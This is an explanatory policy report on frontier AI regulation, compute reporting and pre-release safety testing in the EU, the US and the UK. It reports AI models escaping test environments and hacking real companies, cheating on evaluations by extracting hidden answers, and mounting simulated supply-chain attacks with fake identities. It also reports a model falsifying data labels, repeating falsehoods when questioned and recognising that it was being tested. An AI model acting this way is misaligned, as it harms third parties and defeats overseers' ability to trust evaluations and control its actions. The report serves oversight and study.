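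The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its new powers include demanding documents and obtaining access to models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set, reportedly sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

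Little of this material becomes public. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the law protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The list would show outsiders which models the Commission supervises, though it might not show how much compute each one took to train.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, makes a company a "frontier developer" once it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or starts training one that it intends to take past that amount. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires documents about the company's safety practices, its released models and certain accidents, but does not require the company to tell the state that it has started training.

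A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses its own thresholds and can later weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

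When or before it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. These disclosures need not include training compute. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

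Developers publish these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with similar duties under the EU's law, where the regulator receives the disclosures. Publication lets researchers and competitors check a company's account, but also gives the company a reason to disclose less.

In California, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Lawmakers had earlier planned to make such risk assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to test the model.

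Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of its four definitions require death, injury, or harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises the risk of catastrophe by doing so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company could plausibly conclude that a break-in like this met none of the four definitions.

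The EU did not hear of the break-in through official channels either. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and publication requirements. But it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and it requires developers to report on internal use at least every three months unless the state agrees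 to less frequent reports.

New York also created something close to a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact persons, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The act sets no safety conditions for accepting a statement, so this is not a licence. The office can require further information in the statement and adopt rules for additional reports, so it could probably ask for the compute used in each training run without a new law.

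| Duty | Trigger | Timing | Main contents | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports under Order 14110 and the proposed rule (order revoked January 2025; rule only proposed) | Run above 10^26 FLOP, or a large cluster | Proposed: quarterly, covering plans for the next six months | Training plans, security, weights, red-team results; cluster location and size | Commerce Department | Nothing, as a rule |
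| EU notification | Model for the EU market above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing, usually before pre-training | Compute estimate and method; any objection to the classification | European Commission | Model's place on a list, subject to confidentiality |
| EU technical documentation | General-purpose model on the EU market, with some open-source exemptions | On request | Design, training, data, compute, energy use | AI Office | A separate summary of training data |
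| California and New York safety frameworks | Large frontier developer | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Risk thresholds, safeguards, security, internal use | The public | Everything except redactions |
| California and New York release reports | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | At or before release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | The public | Everything except redactions |
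| California and New York internal-use summaries | Large developer's assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months or on another schedule | Summary of the assessment | State office | Nothing |
| California and New York incident reports | Critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if life is in danger | Date, description, any link to internal use | State office; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summaries |
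| New York disclosure statement | Large developer active in the state | Before operating, then every two years | Company, owners, contacts | State office | List of companies that have filed |

New York's duties in the table begin on 1 January 2027.

### One training run, seen from Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose a large California developer decides on 1 February to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sell it in Europe. With 100,000 chips running at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example, the run takes 58 days.

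The company has until 15 February to notify the Commission. Its notification includes the compute used, 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the calculation behind it. The company could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but this would be hard to establish for a model trained with 20 times the threshold compute. The company sends nothing to California's government. Under the proposed federal rule, it would have had to report the run on 15 January if it had planned it by then, and otherwise on 15 April.

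Suppose a company trains a frontier model from 1 March to 27 April. EU law requires it to assess the model's risks throughout training, but not to send the Commission regular updates. If this is the company's first frontier model, California law also requires it to publish a safety framework, and readers might guess from this that a large run is under way. A company that already has a framework can leave it unchanged, so they could not infer a new run from it.

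In May, the company's engineers start using the model to write code. By August, on the normal schedule, California should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The Commission may not learn about the use unless it asks or the use counts as placing the model on the market.

The company releases the model on 1 September. That day, Californians can read summaries of the risk assessments and learn whether outsiders tested the model. If the company follows the Code of Practice, the Commission has received a more detailed risk report. The Commission can also request the technical documentation, and it has known the size of the training run for more than six months. California's officials may never learn the size unless the company publishes it.

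Early notice is useful mainly if the Commission acts on it, for example by using those six months to prepare tests and questions. It could not tell from the reported figure alone what the model can do. California's reports contain more information about danger, but they arrive when customers already have access, too late to affect the decision to release.

### How a government could check a report

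In this example, nobody outside the company has measured the 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission can check whether the company's records are consistent with one another. It could take the number of parameters used per token (N) and the number of training tokens (D) from the technical documentation and estimate the training compute as 6ND. If N were 10^12 and D were 3.3 × 10^13, the result would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The chip and time records should give a similar total, and the reported energy use should fit both. These checks would catch honest mistakes and careless lies, but a company determined to deceive could falsify all the records together or send no notification.

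To find an unreported training run, a government would need information from other companies, such as chip makers' records of who bought their chips. A firm with only 1,000 chips of the kind in the example would need about 16 years to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so sales records could rule out many small firms. The records would be much less useful for checking a developer like OpenAI, which has enough chips to do the same run in a few days. The EU and state laws described here do not require chip makers to report sales, so using sales records to check training reports is still only a proposal.

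Cloud companies know which customer rented how many chips and for how long, so without seeing the customer's data they can notice that 100,000 connected chips have been busy for two months. Executive Order 14110 called for rules that would have used this information, but only for foreign customers. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside cloud provider to report it.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and use about 195 gigawatt-hours over the 58 days. That much electricity use would be hard to hide from the power company. But the same chips could have used it to answer customers' questions or to train several smaller models. Inspectors can therefore use meter readings to set an upper limit on the training compute (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP here, if the chips ran at full peak speed throughout)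 and to decide where to look. Using meters in this way is also still a proposal.

An inspector inside the data centre could count the chips and compare the computers' logs with the company's report. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but the 2024 proposal relied on written questions and did not provide for inspections. The EU powers that Wilson Sonsini lists cover documents and access to models, but not visits to data centres. Researchers have also proposed chips that record their own work, so that an inspector could later compare the record with the developer's account. This would require new or modified hardware and a way to stop owners from tampering with it.

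Whistleblowers already provide a practical check on what developers report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool for people professionally connected to AI developers, including engineers and contractors. Users can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. An engineer who knew that a company had left half its chips out of an estimate could use the tool to report it.

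California's new protections are narrower, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may leave out the engineer who runs the computers. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but leaving compute out of a public report doesn't break any rule in California, so an employee who reports that omission may not be reporting a violation.

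By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model or company meets those definitions.

### Staff and secure handling

Checking a notification requires engineers who have run large training jobs and can recognise an implausible utilisation figure or a missing stage of training. To look for unreported runs as well, a regulator would need analysts who can work with chip, cloud and electricity records, and lawyers who can obtain those records. In July 2026, the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to Stan. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts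 and a lead scientific adviser. This might be enough to question a handful of leading developers, but the same unit has to follow the tens of models now above or close to the threshold.

New York will split the cost of running its office among large developers. This protects the office from state budget cuts, but it will still have to compete for engineers with the companies it oversees, which pay far more.

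The reports would also be valuable to a spy or a rival. An advance notice shows how large a developer's next model will be, a cluster report shows where the computers are, and a red-team report may explain how to misuse a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it would collect extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it, but its proposed rule had companies announce their plans by email. A safer system would encrypt the reports from the start, keep technical details separate from routine correspondence, and record who opened each file. California already limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and both states exempt these reports from public-records requests.

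This secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge whether officials act on what they receive. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office must start doing so a year later. Because so few developers are covered, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying a company.

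## How a test before release is carried out

Officials can learn from a compute report that a large model is coming months ahead, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it can break into a company's network or guide a beginner through growing a virus. Before release, only people to whom the developer gives access can run such tests. Several teams often test the same model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI and Apollo Research looked for unwanted behaviour, the non-profit SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology, and the security firm Irregular tested its hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

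The practice is new. According to UK AISI's blog, the British and American institutes published their first joint tests in November and December 2024. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### The agreement and the choice of risks

Before testing, developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each tester, according to Brundage and colleagues, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the tester publishes. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report because OpenAI had shared confidential information. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check for trade secrets and not alter the conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusions after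 the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake its test for formal oversight.

The tester also has to decide which dangers to look for. Britain's AI Security Institute starts by identifying the steps someone would take to cause harm. An untrained person trying to make a pathogen, for example, would have to find a method, adapt it to the equipment at hand and work out why an experiment failed. A test can then target the step where a model's help would matter most, using prompts in a beginner's words, ideally copied from recorded conversations with beginners. The institute also wants to decide in advance which results would count as alarming, though in 2024 it described this as a long-term goal.

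Testing for the harm itself is often too dangerous, so testers use a stand-in. OpenAI asks models to predict how mutations change the activity of SHP2, a well-studied human protein that is not itself a threat, because similar skills might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0.60 is OpenAI's provisional warning line. OpenAI chose the line after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that the choice was difficult. A score slightly above or below such a line should be treated as only weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

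### What testers get access to

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how far testers can get into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

A tester with ordinary access sends prompts and reads the answers. This shows what a customer could obtain, but a refusal can hide what the model is capable of. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only version, or ask the developer to switch off the filters around the model. They also ask to see the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. This can help them tell whether a model cannot do a task, is refusing to do it, or is deliberately doing it badly.

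Charnock and colleagues call all of this black-box access, because the tester sees only text. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the numbers the model uses to produce that text. Suppose a model answers a dangerous yes-or-no question with an immediate "yes" once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only text would need tens of thousands of queries to measure that rate. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word would need only one.

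Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning. The tester trains a copy of the model on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers, which can remove its refusals or bring out a skill that prompting did not reveal. Testing this copy gives a better idea of what a determined group could do if the model's weights leaked or the company let customers fine-tune it.

With white-box access, testers can inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. This helps most with hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. Someone who doesn't know the phrase could send millions of queries without finding it. Researchers have used these methods on open-weight models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

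The developer's internal documents help testers decide what to check. If testers know that the developer removed virology papers from the training data, they can check whether the model learned virology anyway. They can also compare the developer's test results with their own and look for contradictions.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
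|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, helpful-only version, versions from different stages of training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training data; tools and standing instructions; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the tester's data, word probabilities, sampling settings, responses of the filters | AL1 plus detailed test methods and non-public tool configurations | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
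| AL3 | AL2 plus the model's internal state, fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues propose AL1 as the minimum that would satisfy it. Developers have often given testers the model access that AL1 calls for, but not enough time. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. But outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, and Apollo had three days with Astra.

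Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A skilled analyst can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its architecture, and a list of successful attacks on its filters would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting these risks by keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving testers accounts that expire and letting them read sensitive documents only in a supervised room. They think AL2 is clearly achievable today, which is plausible, since developers have already granted most of its elements to someone at some point. AL3 is more speculative because some of the privacy tools that would make it safer are still too slow or cumbersome for the largest models.

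### Getting the model to do its best

A tester who only types in a question and records the answer will usually underestimate what the model can do. Elicitation means drawing out more of the model's ability by rewriting prompts, connecting tools, allowing more attempts and building a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model's results back to it so it can keep working. UK AISI develops these aids on one set of tasks and tests the model on another, because it might otherwise tune the aids to the test.

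The set-up used in a test can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar environments whose rules a model has to work out as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. The second set-up cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. An evaluator who used only the standard set-up would have concluded that Astra failed at more than a third of the benchmark.

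No evaluator can be sure it has found the best set-up. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a motivated attacker could get out of a model. Short deadlines make this worse, because elicitation takes skill and repeated attempts.

### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, including details not available online. The scientists then introduced a mistake, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. The test has 156 questions on 52 procedures. Twelve other experts also took it, and OpenAI uses the score at their 80th percentile, 36.4%, as its warning threshold. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the questions it refused. It therefore did better than most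 of these experts at explaining failed experiments, although a written answer doesn't show that a beginner could follow the advice in a laboratory.

UK AISI uses another AI model to mark answers to larger sets of open-ended questions. Experts write the marking guide and grade a sample themselves to check that the automatic scores agree with theirs.

Autonomous tasks test what a model can do when it acts alone. In cybersecurity, testers often hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a target computer. The model passes if it finds the flag, so scoring is automatic. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the firm Irregular, tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful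 risk to real systems, though the firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's own experts reached a more alarming result. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and let it work without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained privileged access to a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", so their findings may not conflict, but an official who had read only Irregular's report would have been less worried.

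METR tests models on software tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR had trouble deciding what counted as success for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

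Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours with an enormous margin of error. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Relying on the developer's own scores made the outside test less independent.

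Studies with volunteers come closest to measuring how much a model helps a novice. The organisers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well each group does on a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. UK AISI also uses such studies to decide which scores on cheaper tests should cause concern.

Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many participants to give a clear answer. Suppose 20 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many volunteers.

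To test a model's safeguards, testers start by attacking them. In one kind of attack, prompt injection, the attacker tries to redirect an agent working for someone else by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra.

A model that resists each independent attack 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of resisting 100 in a row. For attacks spread over a long conversation, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

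Other tests check for behaviour that nobody asked for. After models had attacked real open-source projects, UK AISI built a simulation in which Astra faced a hard cybersecurity exercise and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world. Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that other programs depend on. To get the code accepted, it created fake identities and first made useful contributions to win the developers' trust.

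Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected its actions.

### Baselines and the order of testing

A score means little without something to compare it with. Human baselines depend on who the people were, whether they could use the internet, how long they had and whether they were paid to try hard. Earlier models are easier to compare against. METR had estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the lowest of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times as long. However, the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the comparison shows how quickly models are improving, not whether either one is dangerous.

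Because there is little time for testing before release, UK AISI planned in 2024 to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If a model did surprisingly well in a worrying area, staff would spend another week or two devising new attacks and reading individual transcripts. UK AISI would use the slowest methods, full expert red-teaming and studies with volunteers, only after a large jump in capability or further worrying findings.

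The plan saves effort, but if the automated tests miss an ability, nobody looks more closely. UK AISI listed this as an open scientific question.

### Draft findings, fixes and publication

The tester usually shows the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, but also want rules that stop companies from influencing the conclusions. A tester may also have to warn others. When Irregular and OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software during the Astra tests, they began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld details that attackers could use.

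When a test finds a particular way around a filter, the developer can often block it within days. A general skill such as programming is hard to remove, so the developer has to add safeguards or limit who can use the model. In both cases, someone should then retest the configuration that customers will get.

UK AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had addressed it, but the institute was unable to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified serious attacks of this kind. Transformer concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the model was safe. The original test was still worthwhile because it led to a repair, though the institute could not confirm that the repair worked.

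The public often first learns the results from a few paragraphs in the developer's system card. Some testers publish their own accounts later. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, UK AISI reported that the model had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The summary of UK AISI's tests in OpenAI's system card did not include this comparison.

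System cards also change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9 September to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability in all settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI does not publish its full internal report on safeguards, because some details could help attackers.

### Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra

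Apollo Research tests models for strategic deception and sabotage, such as concealing information that a user or developer would consider important. It received a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI describes as representative of the released model. Apollo tested it for three days. On two of those days, it had enough capacity for many runs and could see the model's chain of thought.

Apollo used six simulated environments, and OpenAI's summary gives detailed numbers for one of them. In that environment, Astra's task was to assist with research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36% (36 of 100). Apollo also ran a control version 20,000 times, with prompts explaining that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and found no false labels.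 When Apollo questioned Astra after some of the falsifications, it repeated false claims or failed to correct them.

Taken alone, this is a large improvement, from more than one run in three to fewer than one in 500. But Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that it was probably being tested. It did so in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting that Apollo reported and in 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that second-highest setting. Apollo could not make the more useful comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

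Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour across at least 30,000 runs were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The 17 falsifications do show that the behaviour persisted in the new model, and Apollo would probably have missed it with a smaller test. At a rate of 0.17%, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsifications.

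### What a clean result rules out

Testers often find no failures. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants on safety research, and found no confirmed case. How reassuring such a result is depends first on the number of attempts.

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it passes n independent attempts without a single failure is

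(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is the rate at which the model would have a 5% chance of passing every attempt. When the number of attempts, n, is large, this bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 attempts without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the test cannot confidently exclude that rate. Over a million uses, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures.

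With Apollo's 20,000 clean control runs, the upper bound is much lower, at 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million uses. A tester would need three million clean runs to lower it to one in a million. At 10,000 runs a day, roughly Apollo's pace on this one task, that would take ten months.

The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs each of ten prompts 30 times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the test provides closer to ten independent results than 300. With ten, the upper bound is about 26%.

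Real use may differ from the test in ways that matter even more. In UK AISI's simulation, a change in the instructions changed the rate of supply-chain attacks by a factor of 30. Attackers also do not choose prompts at random, and will keep using one that works. Even a very low bound covers only the conditions the tester tried, so the rule of three is most useful for showing when a test was too small.

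### What each side has to supply

| | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A liaison, engineers to set up access, reviewers for the draft | Engineers, subject experts, volunteers for human baselines |
| Model and tasks | A fixed version close to the one it will release, with and without safeguards | Tasks whose answers the model did not see in training |
| Computing | Capacity for up to tens of thousands of runs | Computers for simulated networks and for scoring |
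| Security | Expiring accounts, encrypted transfers, rooms for reading documents | Isolated test environments, vetted staff, safe storage for findings |
| Information | Set-up guide, standing instructions, its own test results | Findings detailed enough for the developer to reproduce |

Computing is a noticeable expense (one run of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000), but experts may be harder to find. Testers need people who know how weapons programmes work to judge whether a model's answer would help one. Some relevant information about hostile groups is secret, so only experts with security clearance can use it. This is one reason for governments to do some of the testing themselves.

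Giving testers a fixed model version can be difficult because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If the model changes during a four-week test, the early results may no longer apply, but freezing it may delay the release. Testers can reduce the problem by repeating a small set of tests on the final version, provided they still have access.

Secure test environments matter more now that models act on their own. In 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It later discovered that in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and investigators found no real-world harm. Cutting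 off the internet completely would be safer, but agents could then not use online resources that a real attacker would have.

On 1 October, UK AISI described new security measures and the work that remained. OpenAI said it would review its third-party testing procedures and focus them on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, tightened its monitoring, and later kept a newer model, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

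## Government testing before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 out of British testing because it had always given UK AISI access voluntarily. American government testers also need developers' consent, and they work under two separate arrangements. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409 added the second arrangement in June 2026. National security agencies run it, and it began as a scheme for testing models' hacking ability.

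### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it after revoking the order that led to its creation. No statute establishes CAISI, and Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that draft bills to do so had not passed. CAISI therefore has no legal power of its own to demand a model, and a commerce secretary can change its tasks without approval from Congress.

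In June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Its new tasks, listed in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and checking foreign models for backdoors. By mid-October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents about its testing still call it CAISI.

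The institute continued to make testing agreements with developers after it was renamed CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

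According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before public release, assess them again afterward and do related research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join a test or comment on it through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which testers need when the questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking.

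NIST describes the improvements that result from its tests as voluntary, and it does not mention a minimum testing period in its announcement. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic included no provision for informing the public about the tests.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if they all came after the first agreements. NIST's wording doesn't make clear how many took place before release, and the number of models may be smaller because CAISI may test one model several times. The total may also include foreign models that anyone can download. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions, for example, that CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

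Tom's Hardware described the five companies as all the major American frontier labs, but Meta is not among them. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed an agreement with CAISI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta staff attended the White House briefing on the new testing framework in August, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, which is separate from the CAISI agreements. The week of the briefing, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a contractor mistakenly gave the model internet access. It would be odd for CAISI to have no standing access to such a developer's models.

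CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At the chip prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about two days of the 29-day, 10^26 FLOP training run. One director left within days of taking the job in April 2026, and the next resigned in July. In November, the director of NIST was still filling in as CAISI's director.

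### Silence since June 2026

The public has learned little from CAISI's testing since the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from that month that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The Associated Press found in November that the pause was still in effect.

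CAISI still publishes guidance. On 16 October 2026, it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects government networks and critical infrastructure. The practices are for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an attacker tricked the agent with a prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident.

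Under the practices, testers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test environment. This is sensible advice after the year's break-ins, several of which happened during tests, but it does not show what CAISI has learned about a particular model.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Most of the June order is about defending computer systems. Section 2, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed CISA to help agencies, states and bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, the most capable AI models. The order therefore treats a model that is good at hacking as both a danger and a tool defenders should have early.

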